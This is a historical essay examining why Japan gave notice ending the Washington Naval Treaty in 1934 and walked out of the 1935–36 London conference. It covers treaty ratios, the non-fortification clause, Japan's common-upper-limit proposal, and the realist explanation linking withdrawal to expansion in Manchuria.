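# Why Japan left the naval treaties in 1934–36: the competing explanations and the warning signs

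## The naval treaties and the steps by which Japan left them

Between 1922 and 1936, two treaties limited the size of the world's three largest navies, those of Britain, the United States and Japan. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 covered battleships and aircraft carriers, and the London Naval Treaty of April 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan left this system in two steps. On 29 December 1934, its ambassador in Washington gave written notice that the 1922 treaty would end on 31 December 1936. This was lawful and is usually called the abrogation of the treaty. On 15 January 1936, the Japanese delegation walked out of a conference in London where the naval powers were negotiating a replacement. Historians still disagree about why Japan left. A reason for the 1934 notice may not explain the 1936 walkout, because a government can want to end an old treaty and still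 want a new one.

### The Washington treaty of 1922

The First World War left the United States and Japan with large naval building programmes. According to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* (1982), an American act of 1916 provided for ten battleships and six battle cruisers, and Japanese planners wanted eight of each. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building such ships, scrap many they already had, and keep their fleets in a fixed ratio. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the resulting treaty on 6 February 1922.

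The 1922 treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, in practice battleships and battle cruisers. *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, defines a capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. Tonnage here means "standard displacement", the weight of the ship manned and armed for sea but without fuel. Article IV limited the total capital tonnage to which each navy could replace its aging ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was therefore 60 percent of the American or British one, a ratio of 5:5:3. The limits on aircraft carriers followed the same ratio, with 135,000 tons each for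 the United States and the British Empire and 81,000 for Japan.

Such totals are quantitative limits. The treaty also set qualitative limits on individual ships. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The powers agreed only on qualitative limits for auxiliaries, the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that operate alongside a battle fleet or independently. No auxiliary could exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 8 inches, but each navy could build as many as it liked.

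Japan's naval planners had wanted more than 60 percent because they believed Japan needed at least 70 percent of American strength to win a defensive war (the "70 percent standard"). Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted the lower figure and asked in return for a freeze on fortified bases in the Pacific. Hughes agreed because he believed Congress would never pay in peacetime for major bases in Guam and the Philippines, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

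The result was Article XIX, the non-fortification clause. It barred new fortifications and naval bases in the listed territories, any increase in existing naval repair facilities, and any strengthening of coast defences. For the United States, it covered the Pacific island possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii or the islands close to the American coast. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and the islands east of 110 degrees east, except those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so Britain could still fortify Singapore. For Japan, it covered the Kuriles, the Bonins, Amami-Oshima, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores.

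The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, treats the two concessions as the essential bargain of the conference, in which Japan got the limit on bases in exchange for accepting the ratio. The limit meant that an American fleet sailing to fight near Japan would have to cross the Pacific without a developed base at the far end, and would arrive weaker than its tonnage suggested. Both concessions were in the same treaty, so a power that ended the ratio would also end the limit on bases.

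Some Japanese officers thought the terms unfair. When Japan accepted 60 percent, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji swore that "war with America starts today!" Historians call the officers who accepted limitation the treaty faction and those who opposed it the fleet faction. The division was also institutional. Kato Tomosaburo, who had supported limitation, had run the Navy Ministry, the service's administrative and political office. By 1930 Kato Kanji was chief of the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans.

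### The London treaty of 1930

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit auxiliaries, and the powers tried again in London in January 1930. Cruisers caused the most trouble. By Hall's figures, a light cruiser's 6-inch gun fired a shell of about 100 pounds some ten miles, while a heavy cruiser's 8-inch gun fired a 250-pound shell more than fourteen miles. British and American negotiators regarded the heavy cruiser as an offensive weapon close to a capital ship, and they held to the 60 percent ratio for Japan more firmly in this class than in any other. Destroyers protected battle fleets and merchant convoys. The submarine appealed to weaker navies because it tied down so many of an opponent's ships.

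On 26 November 1929 the cabinet of Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi settled Japan's demands. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists them as 70 percent of the American total in auxiliaries, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and submarines kept at their existing 78,000 tons. The American delegation's opening plan offered less, with 60 percent in destroyers and two-thirds in submarines.

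Senator David Reed of Pennsylvania and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo worked out the compromise in private talks, after elections on 20 February had strengthened Hamaguchi's government. The central idea was that the United States would keep its claim to eighteen heavy cruisers but build the last three slowly, which Hall traces to a letter of 18 February from Joseph Cotton at the State Department. Henry Stimson, the secretary of state and head of the American delegation, then conceded 70 percent in light cruisers and parity in submarines. He also let Tokyo know that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Hall calls the final terms "fairly generous", a judgement based on British and American records. Hamaguchi's government accepted them on 1 April, and the powers signed on 22 April.

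Article 16 of the 1930 treaty gives the tonnages that the three navies were not to exceed at the end of 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, online copy at NavWeaps). The percentages are calculated from these tonnages.

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
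| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All auxiliaries | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

This only partly met Japan's demands of November 1929. Japan's overall tonnage fell 1,290 tons short of 70 percent, about the displacement of one destroyer. Japan gained parity in submarines, but at a level almost a third below the 78,000 tons that the navy wanted to keep. In heavy cruisers, Japan fell short of its demand on paper, with twelve ships against eighteen for the United States.

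The timetable in Article 18 softened that loss. The United States planned to have fifteen heavy cruisers, totaling 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could not complete the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan's 108,400 tons came to just over 72 percent of the tonnage of the first fifteen American ships. Each additional 10,000-ton ship would lower that figure, first to about 68 percent, then to 64 and finally to 60. The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, before Japan's ratio in completed heavy cruisers could fall to 60 percent.

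The three powers also extended the pause in building new capital ships to the end of 1936 and agreed to scrap enough old ones to leave Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine. Japan's limit in capital ships therefore stayed at 60 percent of the British and American limits.

The settlement set off a constitutional quarrel in Tokyo. Kato Kanji's supporters argued that the cabinet had violated the right of supreme command, the emperor's constitutional authority over the armed forces, by overriding the Naval General Staff. Japan nevertheless ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930.

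### How a power could leave

Under its Article 23, the London treaty would expire automatically on 31 December 1936, except for its rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, which had no time limit, and some provisions on aircraft carriers, which would last as long as the Washington treaty. The Washington treaty had no fixed end date. Under its Article XXIII, any of the five powers could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, but it would stay in force until at least 31 December 1936.

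Article XXIII let a power terminate the treaty without giving a reason, provided that it notified the American government in writing. The conditions were stricter for a power that wanted the terms reconsidered under Article XXI, which had to hold that changed circumstances had materially affected its security, and for one that wanted to suspend them under Article XXII, which had to be at war. The operative part of Japan's notice, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is a single sentence that cites Article XXIII and gives no grounds. Ambassador Saito Hiroshi gave them in a separate statement, filed as *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, which named the end of the ratio system as a basic aim of Japanese policy. Cordell Hull, by then secretary of state, did not dispute Japan's right to act. He told the press the same day that "Any nation has the right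 not to renew a treaty" and pointed out that the limits still had two years to run (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934).

Japan gave notice two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. Missing that deadline would have meant only a short delay, since a notice in June 1935 would have ended the treaty in June 1937. Article XXIII made December 1934 the first useful date for giving notice, but it did not force Japan to decide then.

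Both treaties also required their members to meet again, though not to reach agreement. Article XXIII of the Washington treaty called for a conference of all the powers within a year of any notice of termination, and the 1930 treaty called for one in 1935 "to frame a new treaty". The 1930 treaty also said that nothing already agreed would "prejudice the attitude" of any power there, so Japan was free to reopen the whole question of ratios. The conference that opened in London on 9 December 1935 met both obligations.

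### Chronology, 1930 to 1936

The notice surprised few people. *Naval Policy*, a press report from Tokyo dated 16 July 1934 and held in Papers Past, described naval leaders approving a plan by the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, to abolish the ratios. In September the foreign minister, Hirota Koki, said that the Washington treaty should be allowed to expire in 1936, according to a report from the American embassy, *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. The Privy Council, a body of senior advisers to the emperor, passed its resolution on the notice on 19 December, according to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' catalogue entry for *Resolution of Privy Council* (1934). A leading indicator, meaning a sign that can be observed before a breakdown and makes it more probable, would have had to appear before the summer of 1934 to give much warning of the notice.

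Japan's delegation walked out on the day the other delegations explained again why they would not accept its proposal for a common upper limit, a single tonnage ceiling for the leading navies within which each would build what it chose. Papers Past's *Impasse Reached*, an account of that day's meeting, reports that Admiral Nagano Osami restated the proposal and that his delegation withdrew after the committee adjourned. The others continued the conference until 26 March, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

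| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April 1930 | The powers sign the London Naval Treaty |
| 2 October 1930 | Japan ratifies it |
| November 1930 | A gunman shoots Prime Minister Hamaguchi, who dies the following year |
| September 1931 | The Japanese army begins its conquest of Manchuria |
| March 1933 | Japan announces that it will leave the League of Nations |
| October 1934 | American and Japanese delegates begin preliminary talks in London |
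| 19 December 1934 | The talks adjourn; the Privy Council passes its resolution on the notice |
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice ending the Washington treaty |
| 9 December 1935 | The second London conference opens |
| 15 January 1936 | Japan walks out |
| 26 February 1936 | Rebel soldiers in Tokyo kill Finance Minister Takahashi Korekiyo, an opponent of higher military spending |
| March 1936 | Britain, the United States and France sign a new treaty without total tonnage limits |
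| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the tonnage limits of 1930 expire |

Japan remained bound by the old treaty limits for almost a year after the walkout and continued to use the treaty procedures. In 1936, when Britain invoked a clause of the 1930 treaty to keep five light cruisers due for disposal, Saito informed Washington that Japan would respond by keeping one old cruiser, the 3,120-ton Tsushima.

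### The six explanations

Historians have offered six main explanations for Japan's departure, and many of them combine several.

1. Japan had become a revisionist power, a state that wants to change the distribution of territory or influence, and it threw off naval limits so that Britain and the United States could not obstruct its expansion in China.
2. Naval planners wanted ships that the treaties ruled out, above all battleships larger than 35,000 tons, to offset the greater size of the American fleet.
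3. American naval building after 1933 frightened Japan's admirals, in a case of the security dilemma, where one state's defensive arming makes another less safe and leads it to arm in turn.
4. The ratio branded Japan as a second-class power, and Japanese officers and the public would no longer put up with that, whatever its military effect.
5. The fleet faction drove the treaty's defenders out of the navy's senior posts while assassins and the threat of them silenced civilians, until nobody with authority was left to argue for staying.
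6. Britain and the United States clung to the proportions of 1922 and refused adjustments that might have kept Japan in.

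## What Japan proposed in London and what was refused, 1934–36

In two rounds of naval talks in London, Japan asked for a common upper limit on tonnage, and Britain and the United States refused both times. Japan gave its notice of withdrawal ten days after the first round closed, and it walked out five weeks into the second.

### The opening positions

On 18 May 1934 Britain invited Japan and the United States to separate preliminary talks. The Americans came in June, but the Japanese delegation did not come until October. Foreign Minister Hirota explained to the American ambassador that the navy was not yet ready to discuss technical questions, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers*, an index of the American telegrams.

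In the summer talks, Norman Davis, the diplomat who led the American side, proposed renewing the treaties for at least ten years and cutting naval strength by 20 percent. The British shocked him by proposing seventy cruisers for themselves, up from the fifty they had accepted in 1930, and a limit of 25,000 tons on new battleships. Hall finds that nobody in the State Department had considered that Britain might ask for a larger fleet as Germany rearmed. The two sides adjourned in July without a common programme, but they were closer on Japan. In June their negotiators had agreed to recommend that neither government accept even a minor change in Japan's ratio without consulting the other.

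The Japanese and American delegations reached London on 16 October. Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, presented Japan's case with Matsudaira, the ambassador in London. Davis brought Admiral William Standley, the chief of naval operations. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, and Robert Craigie, the Foreign Office's specialist in naval limitation, did much of the negotiating for Britain.

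Yamamoto and Matsudaira asked for an end to ratios and for a common upper limit for every navy, including those of continental Europe. They also proposed that all the powers abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which they classed as offensive. They classed submarines as defensive. If the other powers kept their battleships, Japan would insist on up to 120,000 tons of submarines, more than twice the 52,700 tons the 1930 treaty allowed it.

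This classification suited a navy that expected to fight near home. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would depend on the ships Yamamoto wanted to abolish, while Japan could use submarines to wear it down. Japan's demand for equality and its refusal to accept any ratio were also new. Less than two years earlier, at the Geneva disarmament conference in December 1932, it had proposed ratios of 11:8 in battleships and 12:10 in heavy cruisers, or about 73 and 83 percent.

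Davis and Standley again offered a 20 percent cut and were willing to fall back on the existing limits. They would accept no increase for Japan or Britain, and they preferred no treaty to a changed ratio. Their cut would have been proportional, leaving the United States with 420,000 tons of battleships and Japan with 252,000, still 60 percent of the American total. Standley also insisted on keeping the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, according to Papers Past's *Ratio System*, a press report from Washington.

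Simon and Craigie wanted to preserve the existing proportions in practice while making ships smaller. They had some common ground with Japan on ship size. Britain, like Japan, would gladly have abolished the heavy cruiser, and in technical talks Yamamoto and the British naval staff agreed to a fair extent on the size of smaller surface ships.

### How the common upper limit worked

Under Japan's proposal, the powers would first agree on one figure for total tonnage, which Japan expected Britain and the United States to set because they had the largest fleets. Navies above that figure would scrap ships down to it, and navies below it could build up to it. Each navy would choose its own mix of ships within the total, subject to whatever the powers agreed about offensive types. Davis said in his speech of 15 January 1936, telegraphed as *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the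 Secretary of State*, that Japan conceded that countries differed in their vulnerability and needs, and offered a "small quantitative adjustment" for this. He also said Japan hoped the ceiling would be low enough to require substantial reductions in its own fleet.

The effect of Japan's proposed common ceiling depended on where it was set. Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told a Senate committee that Japan was asking to change the 5-5-3 ratio into either 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. The ceiling would have covered the whole fleet, but the 1922 capital ship limits (525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan) illustrate the difference. Under 3-3-3, the United States and Britain would each have had to give up 210,000 tons, while under 5-5-5 Japan could have added 210,000.

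A ceiling of 315,000 tons would have required the United States and Britain to scrap 210,000 tons each, equal to six battleships of the maximum size, and Japan to scrap nothing. A ceiling of 525,000 tons would have required no scrapping and allowed Japan to build 210,000 tons more, an increase of two-thirds. Ambassador Saito said in Washington that Japan would discard half its navy for the sake of a common limit, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Applied to battleships, that would have meant a ceiling of 157,500 tons. Japan would have scrapped the same amount, and the United States and Britain 367,500 tons each, or 70 percent of what the treaty allowed them.

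Now suppose that the United States keeps a third of its battleship tonnage in the Atlantic and sends the rest to the western Pacific.

| Arrangement | United States, total | Japan, total | Japan as share of American total | United States, western Pacific | Japan as share of American force there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1922 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% | 350,000 | 90% |
| Common limit of 315,000 | 315,000 | 315,000 | 100% | 210,000 | 150% |
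| Common limit of 420,000 | 420,000 | 420,000 | 100% | 280,000 | 150% |
| Common limit of 525,000 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 100% | 350,000 | 150% |

Under the ratio, Japan's whole fleet would face an American force slightly larger than itself. Under a common limit, Japan's fleet would be 50 percent larger than the American force, because that force would be two-thirds of an American fleet the same size as Japan's. This would be true at any ceiling, so a low one would save everyone money without changing the balance in the Pacific.

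Under the old ratio, Japan's relative strength in the Pacific depended heavily on where the Americans kept their battleships. If they left only a seventh of their battleship tonnage in the Atlantic, 450,000 tons would remain for the Pacific, and Japan's 315,000 tons would be 70 percent of that, the proportion its navy believed it needed. If they sent everything to the Pacific, Japan would have only 60 percent.

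### Whether equal fleets meant equal security

Davis told the Senate committee that parity in tonnage "would give to Japan naval superiority". In a speech of January 1936, he argued that equal security could only mean that each country was the stronger in its own waters. That strength depended on ships, but also on such things as air and land forces, fortifications, distance from other powers and the length of the sea routes that a navy had to guard. Countries that differed in these things therefore needed fleets of different sizes to be equally safe. Hull had drawn the same contrast between equality of armament and equality of security in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934).

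Japan replied, according to a November 1934 press report in Papers Past, that this argument allowed for an American fleet fighting in the western Pacific but not for a Japanese fleet fighting in the eastern Pacific. In other words, the ratio gave Japan a reasonable chance of defending its coasts, while the United States had little reason to fear for its own.

Each government was right if its assumption about the American fleet was right. If part of that fleet had to stay in the Atlantic, a common limit would make Japan much stronger than the United States in the Pacific. But the treaties did not require the United States to keep any ships in the Atlantic, and Hall thinks it could easily have concentrated its whole navy against Japan. Two equal fleets would then have faced each other, each with an advantage near its own bases, which is close to what Davis meant by equal security.

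That would not have protected the Philippines. An American fleet no larger than Japan's could hold Hawaii and the west coast, but would probably have failed to fight its way across the Pacific to relieve Manila. American officials counted relieving Manila as defence. The Japanese, as Hall notes, saw that any fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan.

Britain had the better case against the common limit, because it could never send its whole navy to the Far East. British ministers thought Japan might accept this and not ask for parity with Britain. But Japan claimed equality with the United States, which insisted on equality with Britain, so Japan had to claim equality with Britain as well.

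Davis also rejected the division into offensive and defensive ships, arguing that any type could be either, depending on how a navy used it. This was a fair objection to Japan's list, which classed submarines as defensive even though they had nearly starved Britain in the First World War.

### The decisions in Tokyo, September to December 1934

Japan had settled its policy before Yamamoto reached London. The Supreme War Council, a body of senior officers, worked it out in August and early September, and the policy went to the emperor for approval on 7 September. Captain Fred Rogers, the American naval attaché, reported its contents the same day. Japan would end the Washington treaty by the end of the year and claim equality in armaments. It would sign a new treaty if the other powers recognised its "just claims", but any limit on quantity had to be a total for the whole fleet.

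Japan's diplomats spoke more softly than its admirals about ending the treaty. On 25 September the American embassy reported that Hirota wanted the old treaty to lapse but hoped for an understanding on the size of future ships. In October, American newspapers reported Yamamoto as saying that Japan intended to end the treaty. Davis then reported to Washington that Matsudaira had told Simon not to take this too literally, and that the question would arise only if the powers failed to agree. But on 29 October Matsudaira told Davis that Japan would definitely give notice before the end of the year. The November press report that carried the Japanese reply on equal security also said that Japan would give notice whatever happened in London.

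In November Britain offered Japan equality of status in a form that would have left the actual proportions of the fleets largely unchanged. Matsudaira politely refused on 19 November. He explained two days later that Japan would discuss keeping the non-fortification clause and the practice of announcing new ships in advance, but would not sign another contract to keep a smaller navy than Britain or the United States. He personally believed that Japan would not build up to a common limit if it were granted one, but he could offer no further assurance. A treaty would have given Japan the right to build up to that limit for as long as the treaty lasted, without any written commitment to restraint.

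Two days later, Simon told Davis about the exchange. The minutes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934), also record Matsudaira's view that Japan could hardly accept limits on the size of ships without limits on total tonnage, because it might need freedom to choose which types to build. This was a step back from Hirota's position in September, and it mattered in 1936. Davis, relaying Washington's view, wanted the Japanese to "go home with nothing in their pockets", since any concession would let the militarists claim a diplomatic victory. Craigie thought that an open Anglo-American front would weaken the moderates in Tokyo.

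Matsudaira also asked whether Japan had to denounce the treaty alone. Simon replied that nothing obliged anyone to give notice that year and that Britain would not join. By 5 December, France and Italy had also declined. When Saito delivered the notice, he mentioned that every other power had turned down Japan's request for a joint notice. The French had refused to join, but in their reply of 2 January 1935 they called the treaty inadequate in the long run, and Hull wrote back to express his regret.

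Emperor Hirohito read the draft notice in December and sent it to the Privy Council, according to TIME's *International Words of Warning*. The council passed its resolution on 19 December, the day the three delegations met together for the first time and closed the talks. Saito handed the notice to Hull at noon on 29 December. The day before, Yamamoto had still been asking Standley technical questions in London. The Americans suspected that he was acting on his own initiative and looking for a way to keep the limits on some classes of ship in force for longer.

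Tokyo had approved the policy on 7 September, so what Britain and the United States said in London in October and November did not drive Japan to give notice. Japanese leaders may have expected a refusal, since the Americans had always openly supported the ratio. The September policy allowed for a new treaty, but only on terms that neither Britain nor the United States was willing to consider.

### The conference of 1935–36

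By the time the full conference opened, Britain also had to consider Germany, which it had agreed in June 1935 could build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's. *Die Londoner Flottenkonferenz*, by the German admiral Gladisch (1936), describes what each power wanted from the conference. Britain had little hope that Japan would accept any limit on total tonnage short of parity, so it proposed that each power declare its building plans about six years ahead, which would at least prevent surprises. Britain and France also wanted smaller battleships, of about 26,000 tons, but the United States would not go below 35,000. France disliked the ratio almost as much as Japan did, because in 1922 it had accepted only a third of the battleship tonnage allowed to Britain or the United States.

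Admiral Nagano and the diplomat Nagai Matsuzo led the Japanese delegation. Nagano again proposed the common upper limit, and Davis again proposed the proportional cut. By early January the delegates had moved on to other proposals, but the Japanese interrupted and asked for another chance to present their own.

Officials in Tokyo disagreed about what to do if Japan's proposal failed again. The Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936), citing the *Asahi Shimbun*, reported that the Foreign Ministry wanted to keep trying to persuade the other delegations and win over world opinion, while naval spokesmen demanded an early break. The naval correspondent of *The Times*, in a dispatch reprinted in Papers Past's *Admiral Nagano's Difficulty*, summed up Nagano's instructions as "no rupture but no concession" and doubted that he could manage both. The other delegations would consider the proposal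 once more, but only if Japan agreed to drop it for good if they rejected it again.

Japan had decided to leave before the final debate. According to a London report of 14 January in Papers Past, the delegation had already told the British of its decision. In a telegram the next day, Davis also described a prearranged meeting, at which every delegation would make a final statement and the Japanese would publish theirs as soon as it ended.

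At that meeting, on 15 January, the other delegates replied to Nagano. Viscount Monsell, the First Lord of the Admiralty, said that a power with responsibilities across the world needed more ships than one that could keep its fleet near home. He added that a common limit might encourage small navies to build up to it and so defeat the purpose of disarmament. Sir James Parr of New Zealand calculated that the Empire would lose about 40 percent of its naval strength, the same proportion as in the reduction from 525,000 tons to 315,000. The delegate of the Irish Free State gave no opinion on the plan but asked whether his country would also have the right to build up to the common limit. Papers Past carries a report of the session.

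Before the meeting, a Japanese spokesman had blamed the "adamant opposition" of the other delegates for the breakdown. He said Japan did not want to build up to the British and American level and would not start a race, though American construction up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness. Hirota gave a similar assurance from Tokyo after the walkout.

No delegation had supported the common upper limit, but few supported the old ratios either. Davis told the Senate committee that every power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue them. Even if Nagano had stayed, the conference was unlikely to produce another treaty with fixed totals. Japan could have stayed to negotiate ship sizes and the exchange of information, but chose not to. This makes the walkout harder to explain than the notice, because by January 1936 the ratio Japan objected to was already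 due to expire and had little support left.

### The treaty of 25 March 1936

Britain, the United States, France, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed the new treaty on 25 March. Italy took part in the conference but did not sign. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships and required the signatories to tell each other what they were building (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*), but it did not limit total tonnage.

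Capital ships could still displace up to 35,000 tons. The limit for aircraft carriers fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000, and submarines could not exceed 2,000. No signatory would begin a heavy cruiser, or a light cruiser of more than 8,000 tons, before 1943, although any of them could reopen cruiser building by notifying the others that foreign construction threatened its security. Each government would announce its building programme in the first four months of each year, then send each ship's details, including its speed and guns, at least four months before laying the keel.

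Article 4 of the new treaty reduced the maximum calibre of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if every power that had signed the Washington treaty agreed to conform, including those that had not signed the new one. If any of them had not agreed by the time the new treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest, the maximum would return to 16 inches for everyone. Japan could therefore undo the reduction by withholding its agreement.

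In 1937 Britain prepared to ask Japan to assure it that Japanese battleship guns would not exceed 14 inches, and to warn that other powers might otherwise invoke the treaty's escape clauses and cause the whole system to collapse. Japan refused, according to a heading in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*, and the limit went back to 16 inches. By then the Japanese navy was secretly designing battleships that would exceed the treaty's limits on both guns and tonnage.

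## The case that Japan wanted freedom to expand in China

In September 1931 Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a railway zone in southern Manchuria, set out to conquer the whole region. A year later Japan recognised a client state there, Manchukuo, but Britain and the United States refused to. According to the first explanation, this conquest led Japan to give notice in 1934 that it would end the Washington naval treaty. In this account, Japan meant to keep Manchuria and perhaps take more of China, and the treaty ratio kept its fleet too small to stop Britain or the United States from interfering.

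This is a realist argument, which explains what states do by their power and security more than by law or sentiment. James Crowley's *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966) treats naval policy as part of a security programme that responsible ministers deliberately adopted so that Japan could act in East Asia without other powers' consent. Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) gives more weight to the admirals and follows events from the failed naval talks through the arms race before the Pacific war.

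Kawajiri Toru (2014), as summarised in Miura's *Success and Failure in Coercive Diplomacy* (2025), makes a narrower version of this argument. Kawajiri argues that Japan accepted a 60 percent naval ratio and made large concessions in China in 1922 because it feared isolation and a quarrel with the United States. The arrangement lasted as long as cooperation with Washington was the main aim of Japanese diplomacy. After 1931, Chinese nationalism threatened Japan's position in Manchuria, and Japanese leaders decided to protect that position even if it meant losing American cooperation.

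Kawajiri's argument holds even if the navy's aims had not changed. Naval planners had asked for 70 percent since 1921, and civilian governments had overruled them to keep good relations with Washington. Once those relations mattered less to the civilians than Manchuria did, they had less reason to refuse.

### From Manchuria to the naval budget

The American government tied the conquest to the naval bargain. In January 1932 Stimson announced that the United States would not recognise changes made by force. He then said in a public letter that Japan had violated the Nine-Power Treaty, the 1922 agreement to respect China's sovereignty and keep its trade open to all. According to *Transition of US-Japan Relations*, by the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, he added that the violation would release the United States from the non-fortification clause. The ratio became a worse deal for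 Japan if its army's conduct in China could end the limit on American bases.

In March 1933, after the League of Nations had refused to accept Manchukuo, Japan gave notice that it would leave. This alarmed the Japanese navy because Japan governed the Marianas, the Carolines and the Marshalls under a League mandate and might lose them. The concern had little to do with China, since the islands lay across both routes by which Japanese planners expected an American fleet to approach. Inoue Toshikazu, in *Japanese Diplomacy after Withdrawal from the League of Nations* (1985), found that Osumi, the navy minister, had privately argued against leaving the League because of the risk to the islands. The Foreign Ministry held that Japan could keep them because the victorious Allies, not the League, had granted the mandate.

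The navy began to call the islands Japan's lifeline at sea, as Manchuria was its lifeline on land. Ito Miyoji, a member of the Privy Council, wanted the council to approve the withdrawal only if the navy expanded as far as possible. The conquest of Manchuria therefore did create a demand for ships, but partly for a different reason from the one in the realist argument. The navy wanted to defend islands that the conquest had put at risk, and it could have wanted this without any ambitions in China.

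In October 1933 the prime minister and the foreign, finance, army and navy ministers met five times, as the Five Ministers' Conference, to settle policy after the withdrawal from the League. Osumi opened the first meeting by raising the defence of the islands against the United States and the shipbuilding it would require. In its policy paper, the navy predicted a clash with Britain and the United States at the naval conference of 1935, and probably a dispute over the islands when Japan's notice to the League ran out. According to Inoue, the navy and the Foreign Ministry quarrelled for so long over American policy that the ministers hardly reached the army's business. Osumi hinted that he would resign. To pay for the navy's additional programme, the army gave up 10 million yen from its budget and the government borrowed another 5 million.

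Commander Ishikawa Shingo, a leading member of the fleet faction, connected the navy's case to China more directly. In a memorandum on the next naval conference, he wrote that Japan's policy in Manchuria and Mongolia and America's policy in East Asia were moving quickly towards a final reckoning. He saw no sign that Washington would change its policy, and he thought it was showing that it was ready to defend that policy by force.

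Ishikawa's memorandum, written about a year before Japan gave notice, contains nearly the whole realist argument. But it was one naval officer's private view, and it fits badly with another part of Kawajiri's account, in which American passivity over Manchuria encouraged those who wanted to leave the treaty. The realist case requires the United States to have been dangerous enough to justify a larger fleet, yet passive enough that leaving was safe. These could both be true if Japanese officers expected the danger to come later.

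Others also linked the naval question to China that month. The army minister, Araki Sadao, proposed that the Pacific powers hold a conference in 1935 to revise the Nine-Power Treaty, though Time's *Araki on His Own* reported that he had consulted neither the prime minister nor the cabinet. The Evening Post's *Peace in Far East* (1933) reported that semi-official opinion in Berlin welcomed the idea as a chance to overhaul that treaty and the naval treaties together. The Timaru Herald's *Restive Japan* (1933) carried the argument that Japanese policy in China would suffer if the Chinese believed that dangers elsewhere were tying Japan down. By this reasoning, a stronger fleet would help Japan in China even if it never fought, because the Chinese would have less hope of rescue.

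### A fleet to support the policy

On 17 April 1934 Amau Eiji, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, told reporters that Japan had a special responsibility for peace in East Asia. He said Japan would oppose foreign loans, aircraft and military advisers that might help China resist Japan. Hull replied with a note on 28 April, and later asked the Japanese ambassador whether Tokyo disagreed with it. The ambassador said his government accepted the fundamentals but felt it had a special interest in preserving peace and order in China, according to an American record of the conversation hosted by ibiblio.

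The cabinet may not have planned Amau's statement. *War and Diplomacy in Modern Japan*, Hattori's (2025) biography of Hirota, calls it the foreign minister's first mistake. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, thought Amau and officials like him were trying to protect their careers by pleasing the military. But Japanese diplomats kept repeating the claim for weeks, so it must have been close to what the government believed.

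On 9 May Osumi told Japan's prefectural governors that the coming conference affected the "national destiny", and that Japan must use it to "free ourselves of the restrictions of naval treaties". The Press Association's *The Japanese Navy* reports that he was worried about how other powers were arming, especially in the Far East. He spoke three weeks after Amau's statement, and the two look like parts of a single policy, but Osumi spoke of national defence, and neither man is known to have been acting on the other's plans.

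Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo publicly linked naval strength to Japan's aims in East Asia. He spoke in Tokyo on 10 November 1934, while Yamamoto was negotiating in London, and Miwa (2014) reprints the speech in *Nomura Kichisaburo's "The Emergency and Our National Defence"*. Nomura said that a navy existed both to protect the country and to support its policy, and that Japan had declared itself the stabilising power in East Asia. He said Britain did not want Japan to do as it liked around Shanghai and the Yangtze, and the Americans did not want it to dominate the region. Where their wishes conflicted with Japan's, Japan needed the strength to advance its own gradually. He added that the Americans seemed to think a 5:5:5 ratio would give Japan supremacy in the Far East.

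Miwa counts Nomura among the supporters of naval limitation, so the speech is better evidence than anything from Ishikawa. If an admiral of the treaty faction believed that the fleet had to support Japan's claims in East Asia, the belief was not confined to the treaty's opponents. However, Nomura was explaining a decision the government had already made, and he was speaking at a patriotic rally. He also gave reasons unrelated to China, comparing the treaty to clothes that a young man had outgrown.

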